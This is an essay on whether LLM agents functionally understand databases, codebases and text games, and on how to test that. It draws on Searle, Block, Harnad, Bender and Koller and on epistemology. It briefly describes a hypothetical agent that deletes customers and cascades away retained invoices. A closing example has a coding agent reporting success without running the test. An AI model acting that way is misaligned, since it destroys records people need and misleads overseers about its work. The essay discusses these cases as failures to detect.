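# Do Large Language Model Agents Understand the Structures They Act In? Criteria, Functional Tests and Trust in Their Objectives

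## What the question asks

A large language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, writes an action, reads the result and writes the next action, until the task ends or it reaches a limit. Companies and researchers now run such agents on databases, program code, file systems, web browsers and simulated worlds. Each of these environments has a structure that determines what an action does. For example, deleting one record can remove others, and renaming a function can break the files that call it. An agent may reach its goal with a good grasp of this structure or with hardly any. Whether it understands what it acts on, and in what sense, is a question for philosophy as much as for machine learning. It is also a practical question, because people who give an agent access to a live system rely on it in situations nobody has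 tested.

### From predicting text to taking actions

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how developers then fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses, and on people's judgements about which responses they prefer. Both procedures change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The weights stay fixed after training. When the model is in use, it still assigns probabilities to the next token, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

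Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a harness, the software that supplies the model with tools, memory and context. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness composes the prompt and checks the output for tool calls, such as a database query or a shell command. It then executes the call and pastes the result into the next prompt. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes the usual template as a model run repeatedly over a growing text log of past actions and observations. Any information the agent has about its situation must come from that log, the model's weights, or notes that the harness keeps.

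The harness can greatly affect performance. Lin's example is GeneGPT, a language model that researchers connected to public genomics databases. It scored 0.83 on a benchmark of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The component that predicts tokens works the same way with and without the tools. A claim about what an agent understands is therefore about a model in a particular harness, and may be false of the same model in another.

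Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives the loop a standard notation. Let $o_t$ stand for what the agent observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action it then takes. One full run is a trajectory:

$$(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_T)$$

The agent's history, $h_t$, is the part of this sequence up to and including $o_t$. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action, given its history and its goal $g$. Zhu writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of each action given $h_t$ and $g$. For a language model agent, the weights and the harness together determine this rule, and nobody has written it down. The agent's observations usually show it only part of the environment's state, $s_t$. For example, an agent whose query returns ten rows sees only those rows of the database.

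A world model is information in a system that lets it predict how its environment will respond to actions. One simple form in Zhu's notation is $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next observation given the history and a candidate action. Next-token training could in principle supply both a world model and a policy. A model trained on trajectories written out as text learns which actions tend to follow a given history when it predicts action tokens, and how environments respond when it predicts observation tokens.

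Zhu warns that a model that continues a sequence plausibly may not predict an action's effects accurately, particularly under unfamiliar interventions or over long runs. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) likewise attributes agents' trouble with anticipating consequences to a mismatch between ordinary pretraining and the work agents do, and proposes extra training on predicting what happens next. The agent loop also hides the problem, because the harness supplies the real observation after each action. An agent can therefore take a thousand steps without having to state a prediction that someone could check.

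### Databases, code and text games

The structure of an environment consists of the entities, relations, rules and permissions that fix what an action in it will do.

Much of a database's structure is in its schema, the definition of its tables and the links between them. The most important link here is the foreign key, a rule that a value in one table must match a row in another. For example, every order must name a product that exists. PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, part of the manual for a widely used database system, lists what can happen when someone deletes a row that other rows refer to. By default, this usually causes an error. The schema's designer can instead choose RESTRICT, which blocks the deletion outright, or CASCADE, which also deletes the referring rows with no confirmation step.

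In a codebase, the entities are functions, files, libraries and tests, and the relations include which functions call which. If a programmer changes the date format a function returns, any caller that expects the old format may fail, including callers in files the programmer never opened. The structure also includes permissions, such as who may merge a change into the version that customers run.

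Text games are the smallest of the three and the easiest to control. The player reads a description of a room and types commands. *TextWorld* (2018) introduced a generator for such games, with common-sense rules (keys open locked doors, containers hold things) and descriptions that leave out part of the game's state. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) used one of its games, *Treasure Hunter*, with 20 rooms. The player must hold the matching key to unlock a door, and the key may be in another room or inside a locked container. An unlocked door stays closed until the player opens it. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) generated games of this kind, locked a fixed share of the doors or containers, and added keys that were useless for the task. Researchers like these worlds because the generator holds the complete state, so a program can grade any answer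 about it.

The agent's access to the structure differs a lot across these cases. It can retrieve a schema with one query. It can also read a codebase, but the code may run to millions of lines, and some dependencies appear only when the program runs. In a game, the agent discovers the map move by move. In real organisations, part of the structure is also outside the software, in a policy document or in what the staff know.

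### An agent told to remove inactive customers

A company gives an agent access to its database and one instruction: "remove inactive customers". The relevant part of the schema looks like this.

```
CREATE TABLE customers (
    customer_id integer PRIMARY KEY,
    name        text,
    last_login  date
);
CREATE TABLE orders (
    order_id    integer PRIMARY KEY,
    customer_id integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE
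);
CREATE TABLE invoices (
    invoice_id  integer PRIMARY KEY,
    customer_id integer REFERENCES customers ON DELETE CASCADE,
    issued      date
);
```

Orders and invoices depend on customer records, and deleting a customer record also deletes its orders and invoices. The company requires staff to keep every invoice for seven years. This rule is in a policy file that the agent can open, but nothing in the database enforces it.

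An agent can follow the instruction literally with one line of SQL, `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2024-10-01'`. PostgreSQL would run it and delete the customers' orders and invoices along with the customers. It would report only the number of customer rows deleted, and the agent's log would show a success with no errors.

An agent that understood the structure could do considerably more than write that line:

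- It could predict the cascade before running anything, and say roughly how many orders and invoices would disappear along with the customers.
- It could notice that the deletion would break the retention rule, although the rule and the schema sit in different places and neither mentions the other.
- It could adapt. If an administrator renames `customers` to `clients`, the same prediction should carry over to the new name. If the administrator changes CASCADE to RESTRICT, the prediction should change, since the system would now block the deletion of any customer with an order or an invoice.
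- It could explain the risk to the person who gave the instruction, with reference to these invoices and this foreign key. A general warning that deletions are dangerous would not do.
- It could propose a repair, such as marking the accounts as closed and leaving the rows in place.

It might also ask what "inactive" means, which the schema doesn't define, and question the schema itself. PostgreSQL's manual recommends cascading deletes when the referring rows are components that can't exist on their own, such as the lines of an order. For independent objects, it recommends blocking the deletion, so that deleting both has to be explicit. An invoice remains an accounting record after the customer relationship ends, so a database engineer would probably question the CASCADE even without knowing about the retention rule.

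### Facts, success and experience

Suppose someone quizzes the agent before it runs the deletion. It answers correctly that invoices refer to customers, that this foreign key cascades, and that the company keeps invoices for seven years. It then runs the deletion anyway, without having put the three facts together. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding means apprehending relational structure, the connections that bind the parts of a subject together. They find broad agreement on this among philosophers who study knowledge. They hold that understanding is a different achievement from accumulating facts, and that it lets an agent cope with new circumstances and answer what-if questions. They also distinguish grasping individual facts about the world from grasping the principle that unifies them.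 An agent that remembers fifty past deletions and what each removed has grasped individual facts, whereas one that knows deletions follow the foreign keys has a rule that also covers tables it has never touched.

Task success is also a poor guide to understanding. If none of the inactive customers happens to have an invoice less than seven years old, the one-line deletion does no harm, and an agent that never considered invoices gets full marks. Liu and colleagues distinguish "doing" from "knowing". In their text games, an agent may finish a task without knowing how the rooms connect, or know the rooms well and fail because it planned badly. Across these games, task success was often a poor proxy for knowledge of the environment.

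Failures also need careful interpretation. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow from cognitive science the distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on one occasion under particular constraints. An agent may miss the cascade because the harness cut off the schema halfway through, and we learn little from that failure about what the agent would have done with the full text.

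The word "understanding" can also suggest a conscious experience of grasping something. Phenomenal understanding includes this experience. Functional understanding is a grasp of how the parts of a structure depend on each other, shown in what a system can predict, explain, change and repair, and it implies nothing about experience. Tests of behaviour can support or defeat a claim of functional understanding because they measure what a system does, but they cannot show whether it has phenomenal understanding. Two agents that handled the customer database equally well would get the same score even if only one of them had experiences.

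Looking inside the model does not remove this limit. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on whether models can detect their own internal states. It says the results might be evidence of access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and report), but that they "do not directly speak to the question of phenomenal consciousness at all". Lin holds that present models have no phenomenal consciousness, while Van Duijn and colleagues leave the matter open. Some philosophers deny that symbol processing could amount to understanding of any kind, but researchers can establish what an agent can predict and repair without settling that dispute.

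### World model, use and objective

When people ask whether an agent "knew what it was doing", they often conflate three questions: whether the agent has a world model, whether it uses that model when it acts, and what it is trying to achieve.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes three inferences, each of which derives one of an agent's policy, world model and goal from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring goals from behaviour, derives the goal from a policy and a world model. The paper's own result derives the world model from a policy and a goal. The log of the customer deletion contains only a sample of the agent's policy, so a reader cannot infer the agent's world model or its goal without assuming something about the other. For example, anyone who concludes that the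 agent failed to foresee the loss of the invoices has already assumed that it was trying to keep them.

An agent can also have a world model without using it. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that information which researchers can decode from a model's internal activity may play no part in its behaviour. They say a model has a world model in a weak sense when the state of the environment can be decoded in this way, and in a strong sense only when the world model is also coherent, has a causal role in behaviour and supports generalisation to new situations. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) counts a record as part of an agent's world model when the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. An agent's weights might encode how cascades work even though the agent cannot apply that information to a deletion. That agent has a world model of the cascade in the weak sense, but not under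 the definition in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. It seems clearer to call the information a world model and ask separately whether the agent uses it, because lacking the information and failing to use it call for different remedies.

Access to a ready-made world model does not guarantee that an agent will use it well. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes trials in which agents could call a world model as a tool during a task. In the agentic tasks, such as navigation and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the success rate fell steadily as the number of calls rose. The calls may not have caused this decline, since agents may have called more often in episodes that were already going badly.

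An agent's objective is what its behaviour is organised to bring about, which may differ from what somebody told it to do. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* accordingly lists the agent's model of its task separately from its model of how the environment responds. An agent could predict the cascade perfectly and still take "remove" to mean "erase" when the manager meant "take off the mailing list". Predicting the cascade accurately would also help an agent organised around protecting the company's records just as much as one organised around getting the task marked as done.

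## Arguments that symbol processing cannot amount to understanding

Some philosophers would deny that the agent understood anything even if it predicted the cascade, warned the manager about the invoices and proposed closing the accounts instead. The best-known arguments for this view are thought experiments by John Searle, Ned Block, Stevan Harnad, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Only Bender and Koller were writing about language models, but all four arguments are relevant to agents. They differ in whether good behaviour could ever be evidence against them.

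### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he didn't eat it, even though the story doesn't include that detail.

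Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to hand out in response to which others, and he recognises the characters by shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and his output answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

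1. If running a program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle, in the room, runs the program.
3. He understands no Chinese.
4. So running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

A language model has learned weights where the Yale program had hand-written rules, but the argument still applies, because a person with enough time could do the model's arithmetic on paper. Searle says that a program has "a syntax but no semantics". It operates on the shapes of symbols, and only its users take the symbols to be about anything. He calls this aboutness intentionality and holds that brains produce it through their causal powers. He accepts that an artificial machine with the same powers could think.

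The argument depends most on the assumption that any understanding would have to belong to the person running the program. The systems reply denies this, holding that the man is one component and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply may say that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle responds that the English subsystem knows that the stories are about hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

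Searle's thought experiment shows that running a program need not give understanding to whoever runs it. It is much less clear what, if anything, it shows about the system as a whole. Searle expects readers to infer that if the person running the program means nothing by the Chinese they produce, nothing inside them does either. But a process can run inside a person without the person having access to what it achieves, as most of the brain's work does. Searle also assumes that the Chinese subsystem handles only meaningless symbols, which his opponents dispute. They still need a reason to credit the system with understanding, and Searle does not accept correct answers as one.

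The robot reply gives the computer a camera and limbs so that it perceives and acts. Searle notes that this concedes that understanding depends on causal relations with the world as well as on symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. His answer again assumes that if the robot understood, the man inside it would too.

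### The lookup table

The Turing test has a judge exchange typed messages with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) challenges a refined version of the idea behind the test, that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of inputs. Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. The list is enormous but finite. When the judge types a sentence, the machine searches the list for conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on.

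This machine replies sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. The argument depends on the premise that the machine isn't intelligent, which most people readily grant. Block supports this premise with the example of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. He also extends the argument from conversation to a robot, arguing that a system can distinguish only finitely many sequences of sensory input in a finite time.

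The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block does the sum himself. With $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and a hundred sentences to the hour, the number of strings is

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that logical possibility is all he needs, since his target is a claim about what intelligence is. That seems right. But it also means that a full lookup table is never the explanation of what an actual system does. A real system that copes with a very wide range of inputs has to work out its replies from something far smaller than a list of them.

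The same arithmetic applies to schemas. If each ordered pair of different tables in a ten-table database can have no foreign key, one that cascades, or one that blocks deletion, the 90 pairs give $3^{90}$ possible schemas, or about $10^{43}$. No agent can have memorised what a deletion does in each of them. An agent that predicts correctly on schemas drawn at random from the whole set must therefore be computing the prediction from the schema in some way.

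Block points out that defenders of the behavioural view would concede his point if they required intelligence to avoid such an explosion of cases, because that requirement concerns internal processing. He also describes a smaller machine that is closer to a real worry about language models. It would combine a modest store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords, and it might do as well as most people in a short test. An agent could likewise handle familiar schemas using remembered patterns and rules of thumb, so a test needs cases that those shortcuts would get wrong.

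### The dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of a program's symbols could be intrinsic to the program, when it seems to be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The paper compares the program's situation to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, where each entry explains characters with more characters. The program handles its symbols by their arbitrary shapes, and any definition it can consult consists of more symbols. If a symbol has meaning of its own only when it connects to something besides symbols, then the symbols in a purely symbolic program have none.

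Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress that Harnad's problem is very different from Searle's argument. Harnad asks what makes symbols meaningful, not whether the system understands. He aims only at symbolic AI, and he thinks the problem has a solution. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes that solution. The system grounds a basic set of symbols in analogue copies of what objects project onto the senses and in representations of the features that distinguish a category. It can then build the rest of its language by combining those symbols. Harnad expected neural networks to supply the sensory part of this hybrid system. A language model is a neural network, but if it is trained only on text, it receives words instead of the sensory input Harnad wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem for vectors,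 the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent words.

Functional-role accounts hold that a word's meaning lies at least partly in the inferences it supports, which raises doubt about whether meaning requires a connection to anything outside the symbols. Someone who concludes from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" that A is larger than C understands much of what "larger" means. This account works best for logical and relational words. It also suits "cascade" in a database schema, since the word means little more than what follows from a deletion. It works less well for names, because a complete set of inferences about Paris might fit some other city equally well.

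Externalist accounts hold that a word refers to a thing because of a history of causal and social connections between the two, many of which lie outside the speaker. In Hilary Putnam's example, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because others in the community can tell them apart. Harnad's view allows for something similar. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue with GPT-4, he distinguishes direct grounding through the senses from indirect grounding through words. He disagrees with externalists about whether the system itself must have some direct grounding.

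Coelho Mollo and Millière think that sensory grounding would not solve Harnad's problem. It links the word "dog" to another representation, a sensory one, but does not explain what makes that representation about a dog. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, and think the problem is mainly about referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

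### The octopus and the stochastic parrot

In Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment, as Coelho Mollo and Millière retell it, two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself.

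Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intent, what a speaker is trying to get across. They hold that nobody can reconstruct those intents from the forms of the messages alone. The octopus and a model trained on text both have only the forms, so neither can learn meaning. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would fail once a castaway asked about objects it had never perceived, for example how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and in their own version of the thought experiment the castaways may never notice the switch.

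Without the prediction, the argument depends on the premise that patterns among signals cannot connect the octopus to coconuts. An externalist will object that the castaways' talk about coconuts shaped those patterns. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues similarly that people's use of words to refer has left traces in the relations between words, and that training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model. That gives a causal route from coconuts to vectors, but it isn't yet enough for reference, which also requires the possibility of being mistaken. Tree rings lack that possibility, even though they have a causal link to past rainfall.

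Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can supply the missing standard of correctness. They draw on theories in which an internal state's history helps determine what it represents. In one such theory, if evolution or learning preserved a state because it tracked something, the state represents that thing, and misrepresents it when the tracking fails. They point in particular to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fine-tunes a model on people's preferences. If raters mark down false statements about Paris, some internal states will survive training because they helped the model describe Paris correctly. They conclude that some language models can have meaningful internal states, and that neither processing images nor having a body is necessary or sufficient for this.

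Training on human ratings may change little inside the model. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) argues that it adjusts the output without significantly altering the internal representation, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. Raters may also reward answers that please them but are false. Both worries are weaker for models trained on results that a program can check. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites AlphaProof, a system that learned formal mathematics through reinforcement learning. If a model's training history can determine what its internal states represent, a model rewarded for writing code that runs has a much more direct connection to code than a chatbot has to the physical objects it describes.

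Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, and the phrase became the slogan for this line of criticism. The charge is that a model strings words together by probability with no meaning behind them. Keller and Eisenmann describe a common argument for it, that the training objective is so simple that memorised patterns explain the behaviour better than cognition does. They reply that this rests on misconceptions about optimisation. The objective determines what training rewards but not how the model achieves it. Stored phrases, keyword tricks and a working model of foreign keys could all improve next-token prediction, but they would produce different results on a schema unlike any in the training text, so to that extent experiments can test the parrot charge.

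### When the thing referred to is a database row

The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment never encounters the coconuts mentioned in the messages it intercepts, but an agent with database access can read a row, change it and read it again. Programs had this kind of access long before language models. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved virtual blocks in response to English commands. These blocks were data structures, and SHRDLU's programmers tied the word "block" to them by hand. Searle named the program as one of those his argument covered.

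I think Harnad's objection has little force when an expression refers to the row itself. Looking up a word in a dictionary leads only to more words, because the things they refer to are elsewhere. But a row consists of stored symbols, so an agent that follows "customer 4471" to row 4471 has reached what the expression refers to.

The agent receives only a textual copy of the row, but people also see a chair only through the light it reflects, and we still say that they see the chair. It seems to matter more that the copy depends on the row and that the agent's actions affect the row. If someone disconnected the database and had a second language model invent plausible query results, the first few might pass. But to keep the agent from detecting the substitution after it had inserted, changed and deleted rows, the second model would have to track every change and work out every cascade, so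 it would be doing the work of a database.

Searle's argument still applies to an agent that acts on a database. He could run the agent by hand, and some of the symbols he passed out would delete rows without his knowing it. His comparison with a simulated rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, fits less well, because an agent's `DELETE` really removes rows. But such contact with the rows is not enough for understanding, since a nightly script that removes old rows has it too, and nobody thinks the script understands them. Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that grounded internal states alone would be sufficient for understanding.

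The instruction to remove inactive customers, though, was about people. The agent is connected to a customer through a row that somebody else created, and the person can change while the row stays the same. A customer who hasn't logged in for two years may order by telephone every month. Two people may share an account, or one person may have two accounts. The agent can correct a false belief about the row with a query, but queries may never correct a false belief about the person. An externalist would allow that the agent still refers to the customer, as a historian refers to people long dead. A clerk who has never met the customer is in a similar position, except that the clerk, unlike the agent, has met other people.

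Behaviour can show whether that lack of experience matters. Keller and Eisenmann report work by Ullman (2023) that adapted a standard test of reasoning about beliefs. In the test, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Ullman made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, often failed to conclude that a person looking at the bag would know what was in it. Pi and colleagues (2025) found that spelling out what transparency implies removed many such errors. In these cases, words could supply much of what the model had not learned from sight. The agent's picture of its customers may have similar gaps, and someone who knows the customers could fill some of them.

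### Who holds what, and what a test could change

No functional test can refute Searle's position, because he grants perfect behaviour from the start. He says he would attribute intentionality to a robot that behaved like a person, but would stop doing so if he learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. His argument has never been generally accepted. Harnad, who edited the journal that published it, wrote in 2001 that the overwhelming majority still thought it was wrong.

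The grounding objection is still taught. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents text as ungrounded, like other symbols. Some tests should matter to people who hold this view. Harnad distinguishes the original Turing test from a robotic version, in which a system's words must be grounded in its ability to perceive and act. A robot that passed the second test would have the kind of connection between words and things that he asks for. A good score on database tasks should persuade people who hold this view only about words for things in the database. Test results have less bearing on Bender and Koller's view. The answers about catapults count against their prediction, but no answer would refute their definition of meaning as communicative intent.

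Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), arguing that models like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs and intentions in the full sense. They start from ordinary descriptions of what the systems do, such as answering questions, and infer the mental states that those actions involve. Tests can challenge this view, since an agent that could no longer answer correctly after someone renamed a table probably didn't know the answers in the first place. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein are more cautious. They argued in 2024 that language models have internal representations of the world by the standards of several philosophical theories, and they reject the claim that the models merely parrot text. But they found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require, a question on which trials of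 agents can provide direct evidence.

Others think that "understanding" covers several properties, which should be considered separately. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for grounded internal states but do not claim that the models understand language, and Schüle limits the question to the meanings of words and sentences. Block's argument also requires distinguishing what a system can do from how it does it. Evidence about processing could change his view, and so could behaviour that rules out some kinds of processing.

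Searle responded to a version of this proposal in 1980. He agreed that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, but argued that a computer has none. He may be right about the property he has in mind. Agents still differ in whether their predictions change when an administrator replaces CASCADE with RESTRICT, and a tester can check this for the agent a company has connected to its customer records.

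## Functional criteria for understanding a structure

An agent whose predictions change when an administrator replaces CASCADE with RESTRICT shows one sign of understanding the schema. Philosophers who study knowledge have asked what else understanding involves, nearly always with people in mind. Several describe understanding by what it enables a person to do, and a tester can check whether an agent can do the same things.

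### What epistemologists require

According to Beckmann and Queloz, Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. Stephen Grimm similarly describes it as an ability to see how parts "hang together". An agent that knows the schema and the retention rule but never connects them doesn't meet this requirement. A tester can ask why the deletion would break the rule, or which single fact would have to be different for the deletion to be safe.

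Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as knowledge of causes*, argues that the primary object of understanding is the actual causal relationships in the world, not propositions about them. Suppose an agent has studied last year's documentation, which says that deleting a customer leaves the invoices in place, but someone has since changed the foreign key so that this is no longer true. The agent's beliefs about the database may be fully consistent with each other, but by Grimm's standard it doesn't understand the database. A tester can give an agent both outdated notes and the live schema, then check which one its predictions match.

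Alison Hills puts more weight on what a person can do with an explanation. She argues that understanding why something is so means having control of the relationship between the fact and its reason. Someone with that control can explain the fact, infer it on learning the reason, and do the same in similar cases. An agent would have to explain why the invoices would disappear. It would also have to infer what happens when someone tries to remove a warehouse that still has shipments, given only that a key from `shipments` to `warehouses` blocks deletion. An agent that has only memorised a correct explanation can repeat it but can't make that inference.

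Hills's critics doubt that these abilities separate understanding from knowledge. Sullivan, whose argument the philosopher Morita examines, says people already need them to know propositions. The dispute matters less to a tester, who only needs to find out whether an agent has the abilities. Morita also suggests that how someone acquired a belief matters for knowledge but not for understanding. For example, an agent might correctly guess from the table names that invoices depend on customers. If it can then work out the consequences correctly in new cases, the fact that it started with a lucky guess hardly counts against its understanding.

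Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge*, summarises Catherine Elgin's view that people can understand without having the truth, and sometimes understand precisely because of an idealisation that departs from it. An agent that treats a deleted row as gone is using such an idealisation, since PostgreSQL leaves the data on disk until a later clean-up. The simplification does no harm when the agent is predicting a cascade, but it would matter if a customer had a legal right to have the data erased. On Elgin's view, then, a tester should mark an agent down only for inaccuracies that lead it wrong on the task in hand.

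Daniel Wilkenfeld connects understanding with compression. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, summarises the idea as having a compact representation of the relevant structure, from which one can recover relevant information, instead of a long list of disconnected facts. Deletion makes a good example. Take a schema in which every foreign key either cascades or blocks deletion. Let $D_0$ be the rows that a command names, and build up the set of rows to delete in steps:

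$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \{\, r : r \text{ refers to a row in } D_k \text{ through a cascading key} \,\}$$

The process stops when a step adds no new rows. If a row outside the final set still refers to a row inside it, the database refuses the whole command. These two rules replace a list of outcomes for every table in every schema of this kind. Compression can go too far, however, and Wei notes that a useful compact representation must keep enough information to support explanation. "Deletions can have side effects" is shorter than the two rules, but it is too vague to predict which invoices would be deleted.

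### Correlations and causal models

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) write in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that people's understanding rests on concepts, which they describe as internal models that include causal knowledge. These models are compact, need little data, and let people predict, generalise and test hypotheses by intervening. Their example is the progression from Ptolemy's epicycles to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's gravitational account of planetary motion.

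They contrast such causal models with statistical correlations, which in one of their cases let a system score well on a test meant to measure comprehension. The test gave a short argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 shouldn't lose full citizenship for life. The system then had to choose which of two statements fitted the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. BERT, an early language model, did almost as well as people. Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they removed these cues from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to roughly that of random guessing.

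Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether it is a category error to say that language models understand, and whether the models build something like people's causal concepts. They also ask whether a vast system of correlations could produce abilities equivalent to human understanding without such concepts, and whether anyone should still call those correlations "spurious". In a 2022 survey they cite, 480 language researchers were about evenly divided, with 51 percent agreeing that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense.

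Functional understanding can come from causal concepts or from correlations, as long as the abilities still work when the structure changes. Correlations may do worse on a company's database, though. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that large statistical models suit problems with enormous amounts of recorded knowledge, and that human-style understanding suits problems with limited knowledge and strong causal mechanisms. A private schema is closer to the second kind, because the agent may not have seen it before and its causal mechanisms are explicit.

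### Three tiers in one model

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three varieties of understanding in language models, each tied to a kind of internal organisation that researchers have found in these models.

A model has conceptual understanding when it connects different descriptions of the same thing, so that "client", "account holder" and `customer_id` lead to a common internal representation. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it connects such representations into facts and can keep track of them as they change. An agent would use this to register that invoices refer to customers in a database schema, and that it deleted customer 4471 two steps ago. A model has principled understanding when it replaces a collection of facts with the rule that unifies them, which is a procedure that gives the right output for a whole class of inputs.

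They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which a model acquires in training and which then stays fixed, from fluid understanding of a principle that the model works out during a task. Agents need both. A model can learn how foreign keys work from its training text, because the rules are public. But if a status code of 9 in one company's database means that lawyers have put the account on hold, the model would have to infer this from the rows and notes it reads during the task.

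A model that reaches the higher tiers still uses cruder methods. Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms, running from verbatim memory and shallow rules of thumb to procedures that implement a general principle. Many of these mechanisms operate at once, with little central control, and all of them contribute to the output, so a crude one can override a sound one. In one study they cite, a model had a mechanism for judging whether an argument was logically valid, but other mechanisms interfered by responding to the argument's content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises ("All vegetations are institutions") than one of the same form about fruit.

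They conclude that even broad success can't reveal whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or on many heuristics, and so can't justify the trust that people place in a more orderly mind. This holds for ordinary cases, where a principle and a heuristic usually give the same answer, but a tester can pick cases where the answers differ. If someone renames the invoices table `newsletter_clicks`, the foreign key still determines what a deletion removes, while any mechanism that relies on the name will suggest that the deletion removes nothing important. The model's mix of principles and heuristics may also change from one input to the next, so a tester needs many such cases, and the result applies only to schemas like those tested.

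### A profile of the whole run

An agent can also grasp the schema at the start of a task and lose track of it by the fortieth step. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Nijesh Upreti, Chris Sypherd and Vaishak Belle, October 2026) proposes scoring an agent's full trajectory on five measures, each between 0 and 1. For each measure it describes a perturbation, a controlled change to a base task, and the tester compares the agent's behaviour with and without the change.

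- Context sensitivity is whether the agent responds to relevant changes in its situation and ignores irrelevant ones. The tester makes edits of both kinds and records two rates, variation under relevant edits and stability under irrelevant ones.
- Temporal continuity is whether the agent keeps a consistent record of what is the case. The tester plants facts that contradict later inputs, puts more steps between a fact and its use, or extends the session beyond the amount of text the model can read at once.
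- Multimodal coordination is whether the agent combines its sources of information, including its tools. The tester removes tools and checks whether the agent does better with the full set than with the best single one.
- Adaptive interaction is whether the agent changes strategy after feedback. The tester injects different kinds of error into tool results and looks for different responses.
- Metacognitive monitoring is whether the agent tracks its own reliability and acts on it. The tester varies the difficulty, includes tasks that have no solution, and asks the agent to predict its own results.

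The first four measures correspond to common components of an agent: control flow, memory, tools and planning. Upreti and his colleagues argue that current designs usually lack a component for the fifth. A low score should therefore suggest where to look for the fault. They imagine a coding agent that fixes a test by changing `<` to `<=`. After a different failure, it edits the file again, restores the old `<` without noticing, and reports success without running the test. An ordinary benchmark would record this as one failed task, while the profile would record a lapse of memory, a failure to adapt the plan and a missing check before stopping.

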